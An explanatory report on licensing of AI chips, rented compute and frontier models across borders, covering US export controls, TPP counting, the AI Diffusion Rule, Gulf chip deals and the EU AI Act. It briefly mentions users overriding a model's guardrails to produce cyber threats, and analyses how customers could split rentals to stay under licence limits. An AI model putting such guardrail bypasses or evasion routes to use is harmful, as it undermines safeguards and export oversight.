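# Cross-border licensing of AI compute and frontier model access

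## Licences for AI compute and models, and how far they reach

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Governments license banks, airlines and medicines, and since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. In 2026 American controls extended to computing power that customers rent over a network and, for eighteen days in June, to finished AI models. Each licence comes from one government, but the chips, the data centre, the company that uses them and the buyers of the resulting model are often in several countries. A licence that is sufficient in one country may therefore have no legal effect in another.

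Most of the rules involved are export controls, which govern who may have an item, or product rules, which govern what a company must do to sell one, and few are AI safety licences.

### One training run and the governments with a claim on it

Suppose a Singapore company buys 1,000 H100s, data-centre chips designed by the American company Nvidia, and installs them in a large data centre in Singapore. It rents them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. The subsidiary uses the chips over a network, which is known as remote access, to train a language model that it sells to customers in the European Union.

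According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Singapore firm Megaspeed International supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American agencies are investigating the firm for possible diversion, which means delivering controlled items to someone the licence does not cover.

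Singapore has a say because it is the host state, the country where the data centre stands, and its law governs the building and the right to enter it. US Commerce Department agents carried out their on-site checks of Megaspeed with Singapore law enforcement. Singapore also conducted its own inquiry into whether chips or servers had gone on from Malaysia to undeclared destinations.

The United States bases its jurisdiction first on the item's origin. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the H100, so the chips in the example may never pass through American territory. American law still covers them through its foreign direct product rules. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, these rules cover foreign-made goods produced directly from American software, technology or production equipment, even if the goods have no American content.

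A controlled chip also stays under American rules after it is sold, even if a foreign manufacturer builds it into a board or server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A re-export (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or an in-country transfer (a change of holder or use within one) can therefore need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing agency. BIS now requires such licences for destinations including Singapore, under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

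The same rule also requires a licence for hardware going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply more than a set amount of computing power to a restricted-country company. A company falls into this category if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the list at 22 countries, including China. A tenant incorporated in Singapore is therefore covered if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

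The American claim over remote access to advanced AI chips has the weakest legal basis of the US claims. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), finds it unclear whether BIS had the statutory power to impose every part of the new rule without an act of Congress.

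Restrictions can depend on a person's nationality as well as on where a company is headquartered. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, in June 2026 to keep every foreign national from using its Claude Fable 5 model.

China's claim is weak on these facts. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators have barred imports of two reduced-performance Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D. But an import ban covers only chips entering China, and the chips in the example stay in Singapore. To govern what the tenant does there, Beijing would have to rely on where the parent company is based, which reverses the American argument.

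The European Union bases its reach on the market served. Its AI Act covers providers who place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as having systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate those risks, and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). These duties apply regardless of whose chips were used to train the model.

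### Counting the chips

Whether the American remote-access licence applies to 1,000 H100s depends on an amount of computing, and BIS counts computing in a unit of its own, total processing performance (TPP). The limit is 12,000,000 TPP, added up over the chips concerned (aggregate TPP). BIS brought the unit in with its chip rule of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For a single chip:

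TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and neural networks consist largely of these operations. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the data sheet. The formula also includes the bit length, which is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers and the raw rate would overstate its performance. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts.

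There is one trap. The formula takes the rate for dense calculations, and manufacturers like to advertise the rate with sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a network. The specification sheet from NVIDIA gives the H100 in its SXM version 3,958 teraFLOPS for 8-bit numbers, with an asterisk for sparsity. Sparsity doubles standard performance, by NVIDIA's own account, so the figure has to come down by half:

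3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The 16-bit figures on the same sheet give the same TPP. At that TPP, 757 chips stay just under the limit and the 758th crosses it. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, reported about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which agrees to within rounding. As a second check, *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* puts the H200 at 15,840 TPP, and the Institute for Progress notes that the H100 and H200 have the same processing performance. Using the advertised rate without halving it would give 379 chips and make the limit seem twice as strict as it is.

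The 1,000 chips in the example come to 15.8 million TPP, so the remote-access licence applies. This is a small installation by industry standards. The limit corresponds to 95 servers of eight chips each, while Colossus, the computing cluster of Elon Musk's xAI, had 150,000 H100s in June 2025, according to the Institute for Progress. TPP also leaves out memory, so the H200 counts the same as the H100, even though it has more and faster memory and is better at running finished models.

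### What people mean by licensing

Both American permissions in the example are export licences, which allow the holder to send a controlled item to a given destination or user, or for a given use. BIS reviews applications for Singapore case by case. National Law Review lists the factors it considers as American national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the destination's export controls, and the destination's cooperation with BIS on enforcement, and does not include the safety of the tenant's model among them.

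The June 2026 order against Anthropic was also an export control. According to the Mondaq commentary, it was the first to restrict foreign access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The reason for it was closer to safety, because officials had reports that users could override Fable 5's guardrails and use the model to generate cybersecurity threats. But the order addressed this danger by excluding foreigners, without setting a standard for the model to meet.

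Under the EU AI Act, a provider can launch a model without official approval, but the AI Office can act against it afterwards if it has not met the Act's requirements. These requirements are conditions for selling in the EU market rather than a licence, though they may have much the same effect on a company without the staff to meet them.

Developers also restrict access themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic judged a model in its Mythos line too dangerous for general release and gave access to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government, under the name Project Glasswing. This was a private decision, so even if export law allowed a bank in Frankfurt to use such a model, the developer could still refuse. In June the government imposed the restriction instead, stopping Anthropic from serving Fable 5 to foreigners after the company had put it on general sale.

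Writers on AI safety who discuss licensing usually mean a licence to develop or deploy a frontier model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a licence might work. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim. The paper starts from three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models spread fast. Meta's LLaMA, for example, was on public websites within a week of a release meant for approved researchers. The paper argues that voluntary certification would probably not be enough, and that penalties from a supervisory authority come only after the fact, whereas a licence is required before a model is developed or deployed.

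One proposal would license frontier models at two stages, deployment and development. A developer would need a deployment licence before releasing a new frontier model widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it, and would keep the licence only while it met specified safety standards. A development licence would apply earlier, because a model can leak or be stolen before release and because companies use models internally long before releasing them to the public. Its conditions might include security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. The suggested precedents are the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States and the American registration scheme for dangerous pathogens and toxins.

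The paper's support for licensing was heavily qualified. It considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that requiring it for the systems of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It held that licensing should wait for standards, evaluation methods, and regulators with enough expertise to resist capture by the companies they oversaw. The paper also focused mainly on the United States. Such a licence would have raised the cross-border question at once, since an American deployment licence would not oblige France to let the model in.

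No state appears to have enacted the licence they described. The American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before new models are released, and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting requirement. The European Union imposes duties instead of requiring prior permission. China probably comes nearest. Since August 2023 it has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and make an official filing, but the requirement also covers models that are not frontier models, and much of it concerns content. Some of those who described the licence had meanwhile become more cautious about detailed rules. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues, including Anderljung, advised governments to begin with high-level principles under close supervision and write specific rules later,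 because they assumed that regulators still understood the risks poorly.

### Why permits do not add up

In the Singapore example, the hardware needs one American licence for its destination and another for its use, the data centre must comply with Singapore law, and the model's provider must meet the European duties. The arrangement is lawful only if all four conditions are met.

A transaction is lawful only if every government with a valid claim over it allows it. Where governments set different limits on the number of chips, the lawful number is therefore the smallest of those limits. By late 2025, for example, Washington had approved limited exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but Chinese regulators had banned its import, so the lawful number was zero.

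The strictest applicable rule therefore decides when the rules differ only in degree, but rules can also conflict. Under the November 2026 rule, as WilmerHale reads it, an exporter counts as knowing of a violation if a foreign data centre will not or cannot supply enough information to verify compliance. If the host state's confidentiality law forbade the operator to disclose who owns its customers, the operator could not satisfy both governments, however few chips it bought, and would have to give up either the customer or the supplier.

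The parties can also influence which rules apply. If a US-headquartered company ran the Singapore data centre, the destination licence would not be required, provided that the supplier filed monthly reports with BIS. The remote-access licence would still be required, because that part of the rule has no exception for American operators. If the tenant took 700 H100s instead of 1,000, it would stay below 12,000,000 TPP, though an older requirement could still apply if it used more than half of the data centre's computing power. If the tenant never sold the model in Europe, the AI Act would not apply. Such moves are usually called regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity, a company or an asset where the rules are looser while still serving the same users.

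### What a government can do with a foreign permit

The other way to shorten the list of required permissions is for one government to accept what another has already done. By default, a government gives the foreign permit no effect and examines the case itself. This requires nothing of the other state, but the government needs its own examiners and the applicant goes through the process twice. Export control mostly works like this. BIS takes the quality of Singapore's controls into account, but a Singapore approval does not replace an American one.

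The more generous ways of treating a foreign permit suit safety tests and product rules much better than export licences. A safety test produces a finding about a model, and if the test was sound, that finding holds in Paris as well as in Washington. But whether a Chinese-owned tenant should have 1,000 H100s is a judgement about American foreign policy, which Washington seems unlikely to leave to anyone else.

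Unilateral recognition is the lightest of these arrangements. One jurisdiction accepts another's permit, test or rules as sufficient and may withdraw that acceptance. In finance this is called equivalence. The recognising jurisdiction needs the legal power to do this and enough knowledge of the foreign system to judge it, but it does not need a treaty. Without a treaty, however, a company that builds its business on the recognition can lose it through a decision in which neither the company nor its own government has a vote.

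Under mutual recognition, two or more jurisdictions bind themselves to accept each other's permits or tests. Their rules need not be identical, but the jurisdictions need an agreement, confidence in each other's testers, and a procedure for when one side's tester misses something serious. Following the advice to begin with principles makes mutual recognition harder for frontier models, because two regulators can both require a model to be "safe and secure" and mean different things by it. If they prescribed the same evaluation protocol, they could at least compare results.

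Harmonisation means that jurisdictions adopt the same substantive requirements, whether or not they accept each other's permits. They need a common text and a way to amend it together, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. Harmonisation alone does not spare applicants a second application, because two countries with identical chip rules may each require their own licence. Governments may still want it to close gaps between their rules. The Korea Times reported in November 2026 that American senators were considering proposals to align allies' restrictions with those of the United States, which would not make licensing more convenient for exporters.

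Joint certification goes furthest, with several authorities examining a product together and issuing one certificate that each treats as its own. They need common examiners or evidence, and a rule for settling disagreements. For a frontier model, they would also need a developer willing to disclose confidential details to several governments at once, and governments willing to let each other see what the model can do in areas such as offensive cyber operations. Some proposals avoid part of this difficulty by certifying a country's regulator instead of each model.

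## The AI Diffusion Rule and the bilateral chip agreements

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, which required an American licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the United States has since settled much of the access to chips country by country. The rule still matters because under it a single American permit would have served one company across most of the world, and because parts of it reappeared in later drafts and agreements.

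### Who could buy what

The older controls, which BIS kept applying while the Diffusion Rule went unenforced, required a licence for about 40 countries and for companies from restricted countries wherever they were located, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to all destinations. It covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips with high performance relative to their area. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

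Whether a buyer needed a licence, and how hard one was to get, depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent were based. Eighteen allies had the easiest terms: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company from this group could buy chips for use inside the group without a licence if it signed a certificate. It had to promise, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced kind of model. The Japanese subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the exception because its parent was based outside the group.

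Nothing changed for Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS continued to review license applications for those destinations under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refused them unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise.

The rule limited the number of chips that could go to all other countries, including Singapore, India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. The table gives the main limits and the number of H100s each would have allowed.

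| Route | What the limit covered | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | One buyer, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation | All licensed chips in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country allocation with government assurances | The same | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | One company in one country | 633 million | 40,000 |
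| National validated end user, 2027 | One company in one country | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

Under the low-volume exception, a buyer needed no licence, only a certificate that the supplier passed on to BIS. The Singapore company's 1,000 H100s would have fallen within the exception's limit. The buyer had to purchase directly rather than through a distributor, and BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent, so a group could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. WilmerHale uses this exception to show how low the 12,000,000 TPP limit of November 2026 is, since the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much without a licence.

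Above that amount the buyer needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its allocation, and refuse after that. Every country got the same allocation regardless of size, and it had to last three years. Colossus had 150,000 H100s, three times as many as India could have licensed through this route by the end of 2027. Each application had to include a purchase order for the chips, and the licence normally ran for one year, which would have made it hard for a buyer to reserve part of the country's allocation without using it.

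The rule's chip quota was meant to let countries in this group develop any model short of the frontier. Earlier controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from hostile militaries and intelligence services. The new concern was very large clusters in any country.

### The control on model weights

The rule also added a control on model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without its developer and can more easily remove its safeguards. The rule called for a licence to export the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability and acknowledged that better measures might emerge.

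The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published one, on the reasoning that no one would have cause to steal a model when a better one was free. The threshold for control could therefore rise as published models improved, without a new rule. The rule also exempted further training of an open model, up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the model's training operations, whichever was higher.

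Under an exception, companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could hold controlled weights anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries if the facility met security standards. BIS would presume denial of licence applications from other companies. The control also covered models that no American had worked on. If a French developer had trained a closed model of this size in Paris on H100s, the weights would have fallen under American law because the chips did, and the developer would have needed a licence from Washington to send the weights to a Brazilian company.

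BIS put no new restriction on using a finished model through an app or a programming interface, which is the kind of use that the June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted. BIS treated this use differently because its concern in 2025 was that someone would copy a model's weights. Weights can be copied and sent like any other file, and one theft could put a model permanently in the hands of, for example, a terrorist organisation. A developer can cut off a user of an online service, but not someone who has stolen the weights.

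### How a company became a validated end user

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so that suppliers can ship to it without a new licence for each order. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule then split it into universal and national authorisations. Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could seek a universal authorisation, and companies from any country except Macau and those on the embargo list could seek a national one. Each national authorisation was valid in only one country.

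One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may operate them. BIS wanted the owner of the chips to be responsible for the arrangement, so the owner applied for the authorisation. If another company operated the chips, it needed an authorisation too.

In its application, a company had to list the items it wanted and disclose any business with the governments or armies of embargoed countries. An applicant for national status also had to name its current and potential customers and explain how it would prove that the chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested measuring ping times to nearby secure servers, because a signal takes time to travel and a quick reply means the chips cannot be far from the server.

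Next the applicant certified that it would follow a long set of guidelines. It had to be free of ties to the military and intelligence bodies that BIS restricts, and it had to end any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from embargoed countries. The data centre had to meet security controls in line with FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server areas could have no windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or perimeter intrusion detection with a response within 15 minutes. If an interface's permitted output rate was high enough to leak a controlled model's weights within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow, reviewed channel.

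BIS then reviewed the application with other agencies. It aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days. It could seek assurances from the host country's government before deciding on national status. BIS added successful applicants to a public list in the export regulations, which suppliers could rely on.

Twice a year, the holder had to account for its chips facility by facility, and BIS could inspect its records and sites. The holder needed special permission to train a controlled model outside the United States and the allied countries, or to rent computing to a company from any other country to train such a model. If the holder broke the terms, BIS could revoke its status in one country or in all of them.

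### One authorisation across many countries

The universal authorisation let a company build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries with a single approval. The company had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new site and 60 days before it moved chips between countries. It did not need separate approval for these shipments, but BIS could still require a licence or add conditions for a particular country.

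However, only the US government granted this authorisation, and it had effect only under US export law. The host state had no part in the decision, and its own law still applied.

The holder also had to respect limits on where its computing power stood, counting everything that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 allied countries;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside that group;
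- for a company with its headquarters in the United States, no more than 50% outside the United States.

Suppose an American company owns 200,000 chips, all H100s, so that shares of its TPP are also shares of its chips. It has to keep at least 100,000 in the United States. Of the 100,000 it may place abroad, at most 50,000 can go outside the allied countries, with at most 14,000 in any one of those countries. To use all 50,000, it needs at least four such countries, for example 14,000 each in the Emirates, India and Brazil and 8,000 in Malaysia. It can divide the other 50,000 among Japan, Ireland and the other allies as it likes.

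Now suppose that its Emirati customers want 20,000 chips instead of 14,000. For 20,000 to be no more than 7%, the company's total has to reach 285,715:

20,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 285,714.3

A company at the limit would have to add 85,715 chips to place 6,000 of them in the Emirates, with at least 42,858 going to the United States. Each extra chip in such a country required about 13 more elsewhere, roughly half of them in the United States. This fits the description in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* of a rule meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

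The percentage limits favoured the largest companies. Under universal status, a company with 200,000 chips could have placed seven per cent of them, or 14,000, in any one country outside the allied group. A national authorisation would have allowed it about 40,000 in a single country in early 2025, so a mid-sized American firm planning one big foreign site might have done better with the national permit. A French company with universal status did not have to keep a minimum share of its computing power in France, but it had to keep three quarters in the United States or the allied countries.

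### What a government could gain by giving assurances

If a government outside the allied group promised the US government that it would protect advanced chips in line with American security interests, BIS could raise that country's allocation by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP. The rule included a list for countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when the rule was published.

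The second benefit could be much larger. The guidelines made a government-to-government arrangement a condition of national status for companies from outside the allied group, although the main text provided only that BIS might seek assurances first. One company with that status could have held 5.064 billion TPP in a country by 2027, more than six times the ordinary allocation for the whole country. Its chips did not count against that allocation. BIS based these company limits on clusters about 12 months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. It also said it hoped the small default allocation would push companies to qualify.

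A government that gave assurances got more chips for its companies, but it gained no say in who received them. If either side ended the arrangement, BIS could withdraw the national authorisations that depended on it and other companies' right to operate in that country under universal authorisations.

### The objections

Chipmakers and excluded governments criticized the rule from the start. Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits could drive some countries to buy AI technology from China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily count on America for the AI they wanted. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports a related fear that competitors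 would fill the gap and eventually catch up with American industry.

The European Union also objected, because only ten of its 27 members were on the list of allies. Poland, Portugal and Austria were among those left out. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that EU countries should be able to buy advanced chips without limits, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

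The drafters had answers to some of the objections. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, so a control aimed only at China would miss those purchases. A worldwide license requirement would let BIS see where the chips were and give it leverage to seek better security at low-risk sites. The drafters also wanted the largest clusters and the most advanced model weights to spread in stages, so that governments could study the risks of each generation of models before the next one left the United States and its allies.

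The critics' case about quantity seems weaker than it sounded. Small buyers had an exception and large ones could seek validated status, so the country allocations would mostly have held back mid-sized buyers and those that could not pass the vetting. The critics' case about predictability is stronger. BIS set no allocations beyond 2027 and planned to review them each year with three other departments. A government deciding whether to build an AI industry on American chips had no say in the allocations and could not know how much it would be allowed to buy after 2027.

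Whether buyers could have turned to China in 2025 is less certain. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that users complained about how poorly Huawei's Ascend chips connected to one another. But BIS evidently took the competition seriously. On the day it gave up the Diffusion Rule, it also announced coming guidance that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls.

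### Eighteen months on the books

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which BIS now called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The department promised a simpler replacement. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the announcement itself counted as a rule that Congress had a right to review, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, answered in May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO found that the planned repeal in the press release was not final, so there was nothing yet to review. But the order to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, announced in the same release, was final and changed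 what companies had to do in practice. GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted that order to Congress, which can disapprove a new rule under a special procedure within 60 days. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO rejected this argument because the order applied to everyone and was not part of an ongoing procedure that might still change it.

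The Diffusion Rule had narrowed an older clause on companies from restricted countries to weaker chips, because the new worldwide licence requirement already covered the strong ones. With the worldwide requirement suspended, the rules, read literally, could seem to let an exporter sell H100s without a licence to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country to which exports did not otherwise need one. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that the original November 2023 requirement still applied to such subsidiaries wherever they were, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

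BIS sent a draft of a first replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that looks much like the scheme the administration had denounced. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. For medium-sized installations, buyers would have needed clearance before applying, and would have had to disclose their business and admit American inspectors. An operator that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would have needed security assurances from its government and would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. An American official told Reuters that the text had never got beyond an early draft.

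The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the low-volume exception and the exception for allied countries, according to Holland & Knight. It also abolished validated status for data centres, along with the universal authorisation.

### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

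The Trump administration planned to replace fixed caps with separate deals setting export levels for each country. President Trump was visiting the Middle East when Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule, and hours later Nvidia and AMD announced agreements to supply high-end chips to Saudi Arabia.

Deliveries still depended on export licences. Those that Washington granted to Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chipmaker, for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates reportedly had the unusual condition that buyers invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on infrastructure at home. Tom's Hardware reckons that similar terms elsewhere would have doubled the cost of a project. A buyer would need twice the money up front, but it would presumably own what it built in America and could earn a return on it. The condition has little to do with keeping chips out of the wrong hands,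 since a buyer with an insecure data centre could meet it and one with excellent security could fail for lack of capital.

The Emirates later gained a better legal status, under terms that the two governments had begun to set out in an AI cooperation framework in May 2025. Effective 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country from two restrictive country groups to Country Group A:5, which has the most favourable access to licence exceptions (Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, 2026). The licence requirements for military goods and satellites remain, though with more exceptions available, and the firm corrects press reports that these items had become licence-free for the Emirates.

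Under a separate regime for advanced chips, the Emirati government and named companies can receive certain advanced computing items without a licence or licence exception, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). BIS approves the companies one by one and lists them in the regulations. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), companies in the Emirates, including subsidiaries of American ones, can ask to join the list, but an exporter has to check that the receiving company and every end user are on it. The usual checks on sanctions and on the use of the chips still apply.

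The company list probably kept the new status from going further than the US government wanted. The older chip rules exempted destinations in Group A:5 from the country-based licence requirement, so moving the Emirates there with no further conditions would have opened chip sales to almost any buyer in the country. BIS was evidently willing to trust the Emirates with many sensitive goods but still wanted to choose who held AI chips. It kept that choice in November 2026, when the new rule required a licence for the Emirates and exempted transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

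### Recognition, or access in exchange for obligations

These arrangements are not mutual recognition, because BIS approves each company itself. Under mutual recognition, BIS would accept an Emirati decision in place of its own, for instance by treating an approval from Abu Dhabi as sufficient proof that a data centre's tenants were safe. The Emirates have committed to export controls that protect American technology, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The United States can narrow the access it grants by amending its own regulations.

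The UAE's move to Group A:5 comes closest to unilateral recognition, because it rests partly on a judgement about the country and its promised controls. But Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) lists other reasons BIS gave, including the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests. Bank regulators do not usually consider military alliances when deciding whether to accept a foreign supervisor's work. BIS also did not extend the limited trust shown in the A:5 move to chips.

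The reported Saudi terms are even further from recognition. The Saudi side invests and gets permission for particular sales, and the American side does not have to assess Saudi export law. The bargain may well suit both governments, but few other countries could follow it because few have the money to match their spending at home with equal spending in the United States.

Governments can also write export-control obligations into trade agreements. If a clause commits one partner to align its controls with the other's, that partner must adopt the other's rules and enforce them at its own expense, but the agreement does not by itself bring it relief from licensing. Malaysia and the United States concluded such an agreement in October 2025, and thirteen months later BIS added Malaysia to the countries for which advanced chips need an American licence. A Malaysian-owned data centre now needs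 that licence even if it has a permit from Malaysia's own authorities, while an approved company in the Emirates can receive the chips without an American licence.

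## The American remote-access rule of November 2026

Under American rules in force since 2023, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy an H100 but appeared to be free to rent one in a data centre outside China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this gap to BIS's chip rule of October 2023, which restricted advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau but did not expressly mention selling that entity computing power as a service. Demand for chips fell in China and rose in nearby countries, where data centres could serve Chinese customers remotely.

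The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to close the gap. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies before the agency has considered public comments. Its main provision requires an export licence for hardware that will supply large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies. A separate provision requires an export licence for advanced chips going to five countries, whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used AI, because an executive order changed the term.

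### When the rule took effect

Under the official text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published on 19 November 2026. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence for restricted-country customers they already serve. Counted from 19 November, this period ends on 17 February 2027. Some press reports incorrectly said that the rule itself would take effect after 90 days.

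Shipments already in transit on 19 November could go ahead under the old rules if completed within 30 days. BIS is taking comments until January 2027, but the comment period does not delay compliance, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out. On 1 December, Holland & Knight and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) still described the rule as originally issued.

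### The limit on rented computing power

A supplier needs the remote-access licence if it knows that the data centre receiving its advanced chips or servers supplies, or will supply, restricted-country companies with computing power above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The requirement also covers related software and technology, and it applies equally to data centres in Norway and Malaysia. BIS will review applications case by case.

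A rough calculation shows how low the limit is. TPP includes a factor for the bit length of the numbers, so at 16 bits, a common format for training, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Suppose that a cluster of this size does useful work at 40% of its peak rate. The time it would need to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights, is:

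10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

No developer would train a frontier model that way. But BIS also wants to restrict computing power for running advanced models, which takes far less hardware than training them, so the low limit makes more sense for that purpose.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a digital link is enough, such as balancing workloads or replicating data between sites. If BIS counted each site separately, an operator could serve a large customer without a licence by dividing its chips among several buildings.

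A customer could still get around the limit by renting from several unconnected operators. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten operators, it would have 7,000 chips while every data centre stayed below 12,000,000 TPP. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly and quickly. Running finished models would be much easier, since each site could serve its own users. BIS might be able to stop customers from splitting their rentals this way by using another power in the rule, which lets it tell particular companies that they need a licence to send specified items to certain people or destinations.

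### Customers behind the customer

The rule covers computing power that a data centre supplies "to or for" a restricted-country company, even if that company does not rent from the data centre directly. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble covers access by a customer from outside the restricted countries if that customer trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company.

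The last of these could apply broadly. Suppose a French developer rents 2,000 H100s in Spain, trains a model on them and sells the model to a retailer in Beijing. The data centre has no Chinese tenant, but it may be providing computing power "for" a Chinese company, in which case the chip supplier needs a licence. It is unclear whether this single client would make all 2,000 chips count towards the limit, or only those the developer used on the retailer's behalf.

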